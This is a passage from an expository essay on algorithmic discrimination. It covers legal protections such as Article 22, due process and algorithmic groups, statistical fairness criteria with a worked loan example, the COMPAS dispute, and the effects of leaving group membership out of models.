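They expect the cost to employers and lenders to be small or nil, which is too optimistic for lending. Of the 100 people the first lender refused, 80 would not repay. If all 100 applied to the second lender, then based on its score it would approve about 14 of those 80 and 14 of the 20 who would repay. Only half of these borrowers would repay, compared with 80% of the first lender's borrowers.

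It is also unclear how often one model excludes someone everywhere. Creel and Hellman infer the danger from the market for screening software and from image-recognition models, which make similar mistakes when trained on the same database. They do not track applicants across multiple refusals. One figure they cite suggests that American credit scoring was less uniform than they fear. For 29% of consumers, the scores of the three credit bureaus differed by at least 50 points.

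### Groups that no law lists

A model can also disadvantage groups that have no legal protection. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, calls these "algorithmic groups". They include familiar groups, such as dog owners, and nameless ones that a model defines by mouse movements or web traffic. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI creates unintuitive and unconventional groups to make life changing decisions* gives the example of online job applicants who do worse because they use Internet Explorer or Safari. If Safari users were disproportionately women, the law on indirect discrimination would already apply, but the case is harder when a group has no such link to a protected one.

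Wachter considers three ways to bring these groups under existing law and finds that none works. The groups usually lack the features of listed groups, such as a history of oppression or a trait that people cannot change. The usual account of why discrimination is wrong does not fit either, since an employer who marks down Safari users need not think they are inferior. And if the law aims to level differences between groups, a court must be able to tell which groups are worse off, and that may be impossible for a group that exists only inside a model.

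Wachter proposes starting from the interests the law protects, above all people's freedom to pursue their goals and their access to goods and services. A student who knows that a university looks at exam grades can study for the exams. But if a model marks an applicant down for her mouse movements, she cannot respond, because she does not know about the criterion and it may soon change. The criterion then works like a trait she was born with. Wachter calls this artificial immutability and identifies five sources: criteria may be opaque, vague or unstable, people may not know they belong to a group or may not have chosen to, and there may be no social concept for the group.

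The theory explains the browser case well. Anyone can change browsers in a minute, so the disadvantage depends on secrecy. If the employer announced the criterion, applicants would switch and their choice of browser would stop predicting anything. Brand argues separately that a lender who refused a loan because of a browser might be giving an accurate explanation but not a valid reason. Announcing that dog ownership counts against applicants would not help dog owners much, because they would have to choose between the loan and the dog. Moreau's idea of deliberative freedom may explain that case better.

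Wachter's theory would also cover much human judgment. A recruiter who rejects applicants for weak handshakes creates a group whose members do not know they belong to it or why they keep failing. There is no obvious reason to protect them only when a computer makes the decision.

Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a related problem with prices. Suppose 90% of the people in a wealthy postcode ignore prices, so an online store charges more there. A poor student who rents a room in that postcode also pays more. Discrimination law barely covers such errors. Making wealth a protected characteristic would be a clumsy remedy, because rich people could then challenge higher tax rates on high incomes.

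The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open-ended list of protected grounds, prohibiting discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names. Taken literally, this wording would stop a hospital from requiring its surgeons to have medical diplomas. Zuiderveen Borgesius concludes that the Charter cannot forbid every distinction, but it is unclear which unlisted grounds it does cover. The EU directives are narrower. Outside employment, they cover sex and ethnic origin but not religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, although many member states have filled this gap.

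### Duties to explain, listen and correct

Several other laws protect people from unfair decisions whatever group they belong to. The broadest in Europe is data protection law. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) summarises the law's principles, which require organisations to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and transparently", for a purpose they specify in advance, and to collect no more than they need. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, which would help the applicant with someone else's bankruptcy in her file.

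Article 22 of that regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, she can give her view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the European Court of Justice applied the article to the German credit agency SCHUFA, because a lender had relied heavily on its score. In 2025 the court held that people have a right to an explanation they can understand of how such a decision used their data. Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in 2025 but kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision.

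The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links Feinberg's two kinds of complaint to separate guarantees in the US Constitution, comparative complaints to equal protection and non-comparative ones to due process. Due process binds only governments, and only when they deprive someone of life, liberty or property, which can include a public job or benefit. In 1970 the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. In 2017 a federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim because secret software rated their work and they could not check its scores. But a year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed judges to consider a secret risk score in sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence.

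American lenders must also give reasons when they refuse credit. According to Creel and Hellman, this duty discourages lenders from using forbidden reasons, shows applicants what they could improve, and lets them correct false information. American employers rarely owe a rejected applicant any reason, and in nearly every state they can dismiss a worker without one. After a qualifying period, British employees can challenge a dismissal as unfair whatever their race or sex, and a tribunal will examine the employer's reason and procedure. Colorado moved in 2026 towards notice and human review for automated decisions.

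These duties have limits. A lender can satisfy a duty to explain by truthfully telling an applicant that her browser counted against her. Human review helps only if the reviewer has something new to consider. In the loan example, a reviewer who sees only the low scores cannot tell which refused applicants would repay, but one who also has their rent records can. Zuiderveen Borgesius also warns that people may rubber-stamp a computer's advice because they lack the time or skill to question it, or want to avoid responsibility.

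Human review can even bring discrimination back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2019 study by Alex Albright in which judges could override bail recommendations that were based on risk scores. The judges were more likely to demand cash bail against the recommendation when the defendant was Black.

### Wider discrimination law or separate rules

Wachter wants anti-discrimination law to cover algorithmic groups because their members lose the same things as members of protected groups, such as access to jobs and credit. A wider law would also give them a stronger remedy than a right to an explanation, because the decision-maker would have to justify its rule, not just describe it.

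Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, defends the existing law. People disagree about what fairness requires, and no rule can require decision-makers to maximise it. Discrimination law is instead a side constraint that rules out certain ways of deciding and otherwise leaves employers and lenders free to pursue their own goals. Nachbar thinks it already deals with most complaints about unfair algorithms. It does not deal with the two hard cases, though, because neither the Williams graduate nor the Safari user has a claim unless the model also disadvantages a protected group.

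It would be hard to limit a wider law. If the law protected every group, almost any criterion would disadvantage one of them. The cut-off in the loan example disadvantages low scorers, who could then demand a justification, and employers would have to defend every qualification they require. Zuiderveen Borgesius prefers separate rules for each sector because the values at stake differ. For example, a wrong price for a book costs someone a few euros, while a wrong risk score may keep a defendant in jail.

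Separate rules suit both hard cases better. A court that orders one lender to reconsider the Williams graduate leaves every other lender's refusal in place, but a financial regulator could limit how far the whole market depends on one score. For the Safari user, a hiring rule could require employers to disclose their criteria and show that each is relevant to the job. Such rules would need effective enforcement, including a burden of proof on the employer, since the applicant cannot see the model. They would also complicate some claims, because a woman whom a program rejected partly for her browser and partly for her race might have to bring two cases under two statutes.

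## Statistical criteria of fairness

Deciding whether someone's web browser or diploma is a relevant reason to reject them requires argument. Computer scientists have looked for fairness tests that require less argument, and most of these tests use only a table of decisions and outcomes. The tests are precise, but the best-known ones conflict with one another, and none is a legal test of discrimination.

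### Comparing groups

Let D be the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), Y the outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not) and G the applicant's group. Then P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of applicants in group A whom the lender approves.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Equalized odds requires equal error rates among people with the same true outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced it as an alternative to demographic parity:

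P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The lender has to approve the same share of reliable borrowers (y = 1) in every group, and the same share of unreliable borrowers (y = 0) in every group. Hardt et al. also propose a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which keeps only the first requirement.

Predictive parity requires approved applicants to repay equally often in each group:

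P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Calibration applies the same idea to every score s, not only to the scores that lead to approval:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

The loan example gives these results:

| Criterion | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approved, among all applicants | 70% | 30% |
| Equalized odds | Refused, among those who would repay | 9.7% (6 of 62) | 36.8% (14 of 38) |
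| Equalized odds | Approved, among those who would not repay | 36.8% (14 of 38) | 9.7% (6 of 62) |
| Predictive parity | Would repay, among those approved | 80% | 80% |
| Calibration | Would repay, among high and low scorers | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |

The lender meets predictive parity and calibration but fails the other two criteria. Both kinds of error favour group A, because its reliable members are seldom refused a loan and its unreliable members often get one.

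Calibration guarantees predictive parity when there are only two possible scores. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that this does not hold when there are many. If one group's approved applicants cluster just above the cut-off and the other group's are far above it, approved applicants in the second group will repay more often, even if a given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in both groups.

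Demographic parity is the easiest criterion to check, but it does not depend on which applicants in each group the lender approves. A lender could approve 30 high scorers in A and 30 low scorers in B. The selection rates would be equal, but only 6 of the 30 borrowers in B would repay, and the lender could later cite their defaults as a reason to avoid B. A lender with perfect foresight would also fail the criterion whenever base rates differ. Hardt and his co-authors think such a lender could hardly count as discriminatory, since it would only be acting on what people actually do.

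### Why the criteria conflict

The lender could not have met every criterion by being more careful with the same score. Chouldechova shows why with a formula that connects the error rates to the base rate. Let p be a group's base rate, V the share of approved applicants who repay, R the share of reliable borrowers that the lender approves, and W the share of unreliable borrowers that it approves. Then:

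W = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × R

The formula follows from counting approvals in a group of 100. The lender approves 100 × p × R people who repay and 100 × (1 − p) × W who default, and V fixes the ratio between those two numbers. The formula gives 36.8% for group A (62/38 × 20/80 × 56/62) and 9.7% for group B (38/62 × 20/80 × 24/38).

Suppose V and R are the same in both groups. Then W has to differ, because the first term, p/(1 − p), is 1.63 in A and 0.61 in B. For a lender that approves at least one reliable applicant, the only exception is when V is 1, since nobody it approves then defaults and W is zero in both groups.

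The lender can still try to close the gap. It now refuses 14 of the 38 reliable borrowers in B, and to match A's rate of 9.7% it could refuse only about 4, so it would have to approve about 10 more from among B's low scorers. It cannot tell which low scorers are reliable, and only one in five would repay, so it would have to approve about 52 of them to include 10 who are. B's approvals would rise from 30 to about 82, and the share of B's approved applicants who repay would fall from 80% to about 42%. Equalized odds would still fail, because the lender would approve 76% of the unreliable borrowers in B and 37% in A.

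Hardt and his co-authors describe how to meet equalized odds fully by adjusting the decisions in both groups, partly at random. In the loan example, the lender would approve 55 of A's 70 high scorers, chosen at random. In B it would approve all 30 high scorers and a random 15 of the 70 low scorers. This would approve 71% of reliable borrowers and 29% of unreliable ones in each group. Predictive parity would fail, since approved applicants would repay 80% of the time in A and 60% in B. The lender would still make 100 loans, but 71 borrowers would repay instead of 80, and 15 high scorers in A would no longer get loans.

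Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. If the lender approves reliable borrowers more often than unreliable ones, at the same rates in each group, it will approve a larger share of the group with proportionally more reliable borrowers. It can meet both criteria only by approving reliable and unreliable borrowers equally often, which makes its score useless.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. Its first condition is a stricter form of calibration, under which 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 must repay in each group. It also requires that reliable people have the same average score in both groups, and that unreliable people do too. If a high score in the loan example counts as 0.8 and a low one as 0.2, the score is calibrated, but reliable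 borrowers average 0.74 in A and 0.58 in B.

A few lines of algebra show that this is unavoidable. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Call the average score of reliable people x and that of unreliable people y. Then p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to:

y × (1 − p)/p = 1 − x

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only if y is 0 and x is 1, which means the score predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly.

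All three conditions can therefore hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and his co-authors also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. An experienced loan officer who assigns scores faces the same conflict as software does, although fewer people will check the officer's error rates.

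### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of people the tool had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did, Black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

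Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both races. Academics led by Anthony Flores found that the scores were calibrated. Some critics also objected that ProPublica had set the line for "high risk" too low, at scores above 4 out of 10.

Chouldechova reanalyzed the same data, on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and found that both sides had their facts right. At ProPublica's cut-off, the tool met predictive parity, but its error rates differed between the two groups. They also differed at the cut-off of 7 that critics preferred. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended, so a tool with predictive parity could not have had equal error rates.

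Suppose a tool identifies 70% of future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it labels high-risk in each group go on to reoffend. With Broward County's base rates, the formula implies that the tool would wrongly label as high-risk 49% of the Black defendants who would not reoffend, compared with 30% of the white ones. Chouldechova then considers a court that gives every high-risk defendant a longer penalty. If the penalty were two years longer, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about four and a half months more than their white counterparts.

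Mathematics does not settle who was right about bias in COMPAS. Any tool with predictive parity would have produced unequal error rates, so those rates did not prove that COMPAS held Black defendants to a different standard. But predictive parity did not show that the extra burden on innocent Black defendants was acceptable. Much depends on how a court uses the score. The PCRA, a federal tool, directs help to high-risk offenders after conviction, so a false alarm may bring someone extra support. In sentencing, a false alarm may bring extra years in prison.

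The base rates are also open to question, because the tools predict arrests, not crimes. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will be arrested more often even if they break the law no more often than other people. A tool can then predict arrests equally well in both groups and still overstate the danger that the more closely watched group poses.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

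Hinsch thinks the conflict between the criteria is less troubling than it looks, because only one of them, equal predictive values for both refusals and approvals, measures whether a procedure is fair. The lender in the loan example meets this criterion, since one in five refused applicants in each group would have repaid. In 2023 Hinsch defended error rates as a measure of fairness, but he now calls that position mistaken.

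Hinsch's first argument is that the lender does not know, when it decides, which applicants would repay, and an error rate such as B's 36.8% describes only those who would. The lender does know each applicant's score, and a sound estimate should use all the available evidence. In Hinsch's example, an airline passenger who knows that he is not carrying a bomb can work out his risk of a false alarm from the scanner's error rate, but the security staff must allow for the possibility that he is lying. Hinsch sees no general duty to act on what other people know about themselves, and adds that a borrower may know no better than the bank whether she will repay.

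Hinsch also argues that error rates are ambiguous. A gap between groups may mean that the score works badly for one of them, or only that their base rates differ, and one has to check the predictive values to tell which. He does not dismiss the 14 reliable borrowers in B. If a screening program overlooks many capable women, for example, fewer women will hold senior posts, and he regards that as a problem of distributive justice even when the procedure is fair.

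The first argument is good advice for a lender assessing one applicant, but it is less convincing as an objection to an audit. An auditor compares error rates to find out which people are harmed by a policy's mistakes, not to estimate anyone's chance of repaying. She can do this even though the lender could not have identified those people in advance.

Predictive parity can also give an odd result. Suppose the lender starts using rent records to approve the 20 reliable borrowers it used to refuse. The approved applicants then repay 82% of the time in A (62 of 76) and 86% in B (38 of 44), so predictive parity, which held before, no longer holds. Hinsch allows "a range of tolerable differences", which might cover a gap of this size. It is still strange that a change that helped 20 people and harmed no other applicant should count against the lender at all.

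In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues, much like Hinsch, that fairness requires none of the usual criteria, except possibly calibration. He supports this with a thought experiment in which people in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A program reads the labels and predicts heads whenever heads is more likely. With the numbers of the loan example, room A would contain 70 coins with an 80% chance of heads and 30 with a 20% chance, and room B would contain 30 and 70. The program would then miss, on average, 9.7% of the heads in room A and 36.8% in room B. It seems absurd to call the program unfair to the people in room B, since it ignores the rooms and reads every label correctly.

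This is a strong argument against treating every gap in error rates as proof of unfairness. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that a credit score, which is based on the records of people who resemble the applicant, may have to meet conditions that a coin's label, which describes that particular coin, does not. The reply is persuasive about credit scores because a lender cannot observe an applicant's true chance of repaying. It relies on records it chose to collect, and these may suit A's members better than B's.

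Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives a more general reason to take error rates seriously. Predictive parity concerns what a lender should believe about an applicant with a given score. Fairness also concerns how the lender treats people based on that belief, and the errors show who gains and who loses. In group A, the lender wrongly approves 14 people and wrongly refuses 6, while in group B the numbers are reversed. Hellman treats such an imbalance as a sign of possible unfairness that needs explaining, but not as proof.

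Loi, Herlitz and Heidari hold that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment should have equal prospects, regardless of traits such as race. This principle helps to explain the disagreement. If actually repaying is what entitles someone to a loan, reliable borrowers in A and B should have the same chance of getting one, which requires equal error rates. If what matters is the evidence available at the time, applicants with the same score should have the same chance, as they already do with this lender. Hellman's view of error rates as a warning seems the most reasonable, since it gives the lender a reason to look for better records without requiring us to condemn Hedden's program.

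Enforcing equal error rates, however, can hurt the people it is supposed to help. Of the 52 extra borrowers in group B, about 41 would default and damage their credit records. Sharad Goel makes this general objection in the abstract of a talk posted in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, but he also warns that calibration guarantees little. A lender could ignore individual records in B and give everyone there a score of 0.38. The score would be accurate for the group as a whole, and the lender could use it to refuse all 100 applicants. A check of calibration alone would not detect the problem, but Hinsch's test would, because 38% of those refused in B would have repaid, compared with only 20% of those refused in A.

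### Comparing individuals

Comparing groups by one trait at a time can hide how people with a particular combination of traits fare. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of Black male, Black female, white male and white female applicants. It approves all the Black men and white women and refuses everyone else. Its selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, yet no Black woman gets a loan. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem, which other researchers have named fairness gerrymandering. Auditors can check every combination of traits, but the number of combinations grows quickly and many contain too few people for reliable statistics.

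Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed comparing pairs of people instead. Their criterion, individual fairness, requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances. Let d(x, y) measure how different two people are, from 0 for no difference to 1 for the greatest. M(x) is the probability of each possible decision about x, and the function Dist measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

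Dist(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

For a loan, Dist is the difference between two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%. This rules out a sharp cut-off on a finely graded score, because someone just below the line would have no chance of a loan and someone just above it would be certain to get one. The lender would have to decide close cases partly at random.

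The criterion depends on the measure of similarity. If the measure puts high and low scorers at a distance of 1 from each other, the lender in the loan example passes. If it counts everyone who would repay as alike, the lender fails, because it approves some of them and refuses others. This is a mathematical form of Westen's objection to the principle of treating like cases alike. Dwork and her co-authors accept that finding a measure is among the hardest parts of their approach. They want the measure to be public, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. The measure could also include a deliberate correction, as when some American colleges add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students.

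Individual fairness leads to equal selection rates only when the groups contain similar people. In the loan example, 70% of group A and 30% of group B are high scorers. If the distance between high and low scorers is 1, the criterion allows selection rates to differ by up to 40 percentage points, which is the gap between the lender's selection rates for the two groups.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether the same person would have received the same decision as a member of another group. Let X stand for an applicant's observed traits, and let D(A) and D(B) be the decisions the applicant would receive as a member of A and as a member of B. For an applicant in A with traits x, counterfactual fairness requires:

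P(D(A) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D(B) = 1 | X = x, G = A)

The same must hold for applicants in B, and for every set of traits. Checking this requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about what affects what. An analyst first uses the applicant's traits to estimate background factors that group membership does not influence, such as how cautious the person is. She then changes the group in the model and recalculates everything that depends on it, including the decision. This goes further than the but-for test in *Bostock*, where the Court changed only the employee's sex.

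In one example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars fails the test, because members of that race would pay less on average if they belonged to another race and were therefore less likely to choose red. An insurer that based its prices on an estimate of how aggressively each person drives would pass.

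In another of their examples, prejudiced employers turn down qualified members of a group, who are then more likely to be unemployed and to default on loans. Even a perfect forecast of default is counterfactually unfair here, because these people would not have defaulted as members of another group. Kusner and his co-authors would have the lender rely on factors that group membership does not affect, such as a borrower's qualifications in this example. They argue that this also removes the conflict between the other criteria, because the lender would no longer be predicting actual defaults, and the outcome it did predict would be equally common in both groups.

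The conflict disappears only because the lender no longer considers who will repay, and it would lose money on borrowers made poor by other people's prejudice. Someone also has to defend the causal model, and people who disagree about discrimination will often disagree about causes too. The criterion can be too blunt. The lender fails it whether B's low scores result from redlining, from a score that ignores rent or from its members' youth, because in each case those members would have had better scores in the other group. Later versions let the analyst approve some causal paths and reject others, so the argument about which reasons are acceptable returns.

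The group criteria cannot distinguish between the three explanations either. Hardt and his co-authors prove that no test that uses only group, prediction and outcome can always distinguish between situations that people would judge differently.

### Data that record past unfairness

If the British medical school's program had perfectly copied the human selectors' apparently biased decisions, it would have made no errors when measured against them. It would therefore have passed equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration, because each treats the recorded outcome as correct.

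In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a fairness criterion bias preserving if a model that reproduced its data without error would always satisfy it. Of 20 criteria listed in a 2018 review, 13 are bias preserving. They call others, including demographic parity and counterfactual fairness, bias transforming, because meeting them may require departing from the pattern in the data.

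Wachter and her co-authors illustrate the problem with the algorithm that set A-level grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It adjusted students' grades to match the past results of their schools. Strong students at schools with poor records therefore received lower grades than they deserved, and these schools taught a larger share of poor and ethnic-minority students. After protests, the government dropped the algorithm and used teachers' predictions instead. They note that this did nothing to address why some schools had done badly.

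Their criticism is strongest when the recorded outcome is an earlier human judgment, such as an admissions decision. It is weaker for loans, because repayment is a fact rather than a banker's opinion. Injustice may have contributed to a default, but a lender that ignores the default still loses money.

A real lender could observe the 80% repayment rate in each group, but not the error rates of 9.7% and 36.8%, which depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid. Wachter and her co-authors observe that a bank could measure these error rates only by lending to some people at random, which few banks would do. A bank can check selection rates without such an experiment.

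### Criteria and legal tests

Indirect discrimination law uses comparisons like these at different stages, but none is decisive. Unequal selection rates can require a lender to justify its rule, equal repayment rates can support that justification, and errors concentrated in one group are a reason to look for a less discriminatory alternative. A lender can therefore win its case despite failing demographic parity, or lose despite satisfying predictive parity.

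The criteria also contain assumptions that a court would want to examine. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains that demographic parity assumes recorded outcomes are irrelevant to who deserves a benefit, perhaps because the records are biased or reflect past injustice. Equalized odds assumes they are a good reason for unequal results. A court has to decide which assumption fits the case, since the formulas don't settle this.

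European courts have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and judge each gap in context. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to qualify for compensation for unfair dismissal, and the Court of Justice doubted that the difference was large enough to indicate sex discrimination. In *Kalliri* (2017), it found that a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits put women at a disadvantage because it excluded far more women than men. In *YS v NK* (2020), a cut to large pensions affected more men than women because men had earned more. Advocate General Kokott thought the cut needed less justification because it did not deepen existing inequality. A formula that compares only the effects on each sex does not take that inequality into account.

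Unequal error rates can also support a legal claim. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that the face-recognition check in her university's exam software often failed, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that her experience, together with research on such software, was enough to require the university to prove that it had not discriminated. The following year the institute accepted the university's evidence that the software had not put her at a disadvantage.

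Meeting a criterion can conflict with the law. The lender that achieved equalized odds did so partly by refusing 15 high scorers in A. *Cresco* (2019) concerned an Austrian law that gave a paid holiday on Good Friday only to members of certain churches. The Court of Justice held that, until the law changed, employers had to give other workers the holiday too and could not restore equality by taking it away. Weerts and her co-authors conclude that no single metric or threshold can establish that a system complies with the law.

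Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reach the same conclusion from how European courts work. Judges decide in each case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and what evidence to admit. Wachter and her co-authors call this "contextual equality" and regard the flexibility as intentional and useful. A developer who builds one threshold into software takes those decisions away from the courts.

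"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" still argues that judges should have consistent statistics, and proposes a measure called conditional demographic disparity. The analyst first compares a group's share of refusals with its share of approvals. In the loan example, group B has 70% of the refusals and 30% of the approvals, a gap of 40 percentage points. The analyst then repeats the comparison among applicants who are alike in some respect that might justify the difference, such as income.

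Suppose the lender approves 50 of the 60 high earners in A and 20 of the 40 in B. Among low earners, it approves 20 of the 40 in A and 10 of the 60 in B. B's share of refusals is then 38 points higher than its share of approvals within each income group. Income therefore explains very little of the original 40-point gap, and the lender would need another justification.

The result depends on which factor the analyst holds constant. If she compares applicants with the same score, the gap disappears, because the lender approves every high scorer and refuses every low scorer. The lender would prefer that comparison, but the applicants would say that they are challenging the score itself. Grazioso and colleagues warn that holding a proxy constant can conceal a disparity. The measure is useful as evidence, as its inventors intended, but a judge still has to decide which factors are legitimate.

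Companies will have to make some of these choices themselves. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including many used for recruitment and credit scoring, to examine their data for possible bias. Grazioso and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the General Data Protection Regulation specifies how to measure bias. Hinsch fears that this will encourage "fairness shopping", in which developers choose whichever criterion is least burdensome for them.

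## What happens when group membership is left out

The simplest way to obey a ban on direct discrimination is to keep protected characteristics out of the information used to make a decision. Computer scientists call this "unawareness". An employer can do it by covering the names on application forms, and a programmer by deleting the relevant column from a table. Hinsch notes that SCHUFA, the German credit agency, leaves sex out of its scores.

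The lender in the loan example loses nothing by being unaware, because applicants with the same score are equally likely to repay in both groups. Ignoring group membership G costs no accuracy when the permitted data X already contain everything that G could reveal about the outcome Y:

P(Y = 1 | X, G) = P(Y = 1 | X)

This equation can hold either because the group has no further bearing on the outcome, as with the lender, or because the permitted data reveal everyone's group, in which case deleting the group column hides nothing. If the equation fails, a score that ignores the group will be wrong about some of the group's members.

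### Other data reveal the group

A single proxy, such as a postcode, usually reveals group membership only in part, but a model can combine many of them. Suppose that each of 25 facts about a customer is true of 60% of women and 40% of men, and that the facts are otherwise unrelated. Someone who guesses a customer's sex from one fact will be right 60% of the time. Going by the majority of all 25 raises that to about 85%, and going by the majority of 101 such facts raises it to about 98%. Real facts overlap, so the gain is smaller, but an online store may hold thousands of facts about each customer.

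Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, describe the extreme case, in which the permitted data x fully determine the group z. If z = g(x), any rule f(x, z) that uses the group can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which formally takes only x as input. A developer could then take ten points off every woman's score without a column for sex. Lipton and his co-authors think such a model should be treated in law with at least as much suspicion as one that uses the column.

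A program can learn to use proxies for group membership without anyone intending it. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The program had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges.

The remaining data reveal much more about group membership in some cases than in others. Lipton and his co-authors also examined about 9,000 master's programme applications that listed country of origin, interests and test scores. A model that used this information to tell a randomly chosen woman from a randomly chosen man would be right only 59% of the time.

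*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis, proposes checking for hidden dependence on the group by training a second model to guess each person's group from the explanations of the first model's decisions. It concludes that the first model treats the groups differently if the guesses are better than chance, but that conclusion is too strong. In the loan example, the explanation of each decision is a high or low score, and an auditor who guessed A for every high scorer and B for every low scorer would guess correctly for 140 of the 200 applicants. The lender would fail the test because the groups' scores differ, even though it gave the same answer to everyone with the same score.

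### A blind score can be wrong about a group

Suppose 30% of men and 20% of women with the same criminal record reoffend, and equal numbers of men and women have that record. A score that ignores sex puts everyone's risk at 25%, which overstates the women's risk and understates the men's. If a judge releases only people who score below 22%, all the women stay in jail, even though their actual risk is 20%.

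The size of the error depends on who else has the same record. If 80% of these people are men, the blind score rises to 28% and overstates the women's risk by eight points, although nothing about the women has changed. The score also fails calibration, since the same score corresponds to a different risk for each sex.

A score that included sex would be accurate on average for both men and women, but it would give a man a higher score than a woman with an identical record. Better data could sometimes remove this trade-off between accuracy and treating identical records alike. For example, if the difference between the sexes came entirely from drug use, a score that included drug use would not need to include sex.

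The question reached a court in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge saw his COMPAS risk scores before sending him to prison. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017) in the Harvard Law Review explains that Loomis argued the judge had violated due process by relying on a tool that took sex into account.

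According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016), Loomis and the state could not agree on how COMPAS used sex, because its developer kept the method secret. Loomis believed that the tool counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that COMPAS used the same questions for men and women and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The state also argued that a score that ignored sex would be inaccurate for both men and women.

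The court ruled against Loomis. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the court reasoned that a tool that takes sex into account is more accurate because men reoffend more often. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. In *Manhart*, accuracy had not been a sufficient defence for the Los Angeles utility. But that case applied Title VII, which protects employees, whereas Loomis relied on a defendant's due process right not to be sentenced on the basis of sex and did not claim a violation of equal protection.

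The two accounts of COMPAS imply opposite effects for Loomis. If the tool adds points for being male, his score was higher than that of a woman with the same history. If it ranks men only against men, who probably have more points on average, he benefited because his rank was lower than it would have been among everyone. Ranking people within their own sex also does not correct the error in the 25% example. A woman's record would stand out more among women than the same record would among men, so she would look riskier than a man with that record. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel later found that women in Broward County, Florida, reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score.

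### Hiding information from recruiters

Many American states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men, who are more likely than white men to have a record. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested this in a field experiment published in 2018. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place adopted its law. They varied whether the name was typically Black or white and whether the applicant had a conviction. They used employers that had never asked about records as a comparison group, to account for other changes over the same period.

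Before the laws, employers that asked about criminal records were about 60% more likely to call back an applicant without one. White applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the employers removed the question, the gap grew to 43%.

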